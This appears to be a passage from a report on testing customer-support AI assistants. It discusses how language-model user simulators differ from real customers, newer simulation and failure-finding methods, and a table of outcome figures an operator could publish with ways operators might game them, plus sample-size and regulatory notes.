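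### How far simulated customers resemble real ones

Most tests before release depend on a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people. Both groups played customers of a shop or an airline in the same 165 tasks, with the same support agent.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was with people. They were too polite and gave too much information at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators complained less when things went wrong and tended to rate the conversations more favourably than people did.

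These habits matter most when testing how an assistant treats confused users. A simulated Tomas who mentions the second charge in his first message behaves like Irene, so a test with him could show no gap between the two. Researchers who tested the retail assistant on different dialects found that simulators can also get the gaps between groups wrong.

A stronger model does not necessarily simulate users better, and a poor simulator is not easy to fix with instructions. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how people differ from simulators, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Real people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. These people were acting out written tasks, and most were English speakers in the United States, so the study probably understates how varied real customers are.

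Newer methods narrow the gap. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses a program to write varied instructions for simulated users, and repeatedly revises the program so that the resulting conversations better match real ones. In blind tests, people took these simulated users for humans 80.4% of the time. Training a support agent on them also raised its success with live users by 23% compared with training on the usual simulators, which suggests that the added realism helps.

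*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes software for finding rare failures. The software saves a test conversation at a point where a different reply might change the outcome, writes an unusual reply and continues from there. In a set of airline tasks, two full conversations per task plus four such branches exposed failures in 43 tasks, while six full conversations exposed failures in 40. This method is good for finding what goes wrong for someone like Tomas, but it cannot show how often it happens, because the software is designed to produce unusual replies. Some of the failures may also come from the simulator, since about a quarter of the new replies did not fit the user's original purpose.

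Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. If an operator is worried about confused users, those people should include some who find the service hard to use.

### Figures an operator could publish

The British regulator's review of vulnerable customers found that some firms "choose only to monitor readily available data", as quoted by Health & Protection. For a support assistant, these data are handle time and containment. The table lists figures that would better measure help, and how an operator could improve each figure without helping anyone.

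| Figure | How to game it |
|---|---|
| Share of users helped, out of everyone who made contact | Count silence as success, or drop people who have left |
| Share helped in each need group, with the number of users | Move easy users into the high-need group |
| Each group's shortfall against help from unhurried staff | Use badly trained staff as the benchmark |
| Share of each group who spent over half an hour or needed more than two attempts | Get people to give up sooner |
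| Share of each group whose outcome is unknown | Fill the gaps with a lenient model's guesses |
| Share of each group who reached a human | Transfer people to staff who cannot solve the problem |

Publishing the figures together makes them harder to game. An operator that gets people to give up sooner will reduce the share who spend over half an hour, but it will also help fewer people. The operator should publish its rules for "helped" and "high-need" before the period begins, and let an outsider check a random sample of cases against account records.

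The operator also needs a large enough sample of high-need users. If a fifth of users are high-need, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about 400 of them, and a solution rate of 70% for that group will have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Sampling 1,000 users from each group reduces the margin to about 2.8 points. The operator then has to weight the two groups by their true sizes when it calculates the overall rate.

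Small operators may struggle to produce all six figures. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026), the FCA said in July 2026 that smaller firms could monitor customer outcomes with a focused set of indicators, provided they can show how they identify and deal with harm. A small support desk could start with the share of users helped and the share with unknown outcomes in each need group. If it handles only a few dozen high-need cases a month, staff can phone those users and ask whether the problem is solved.
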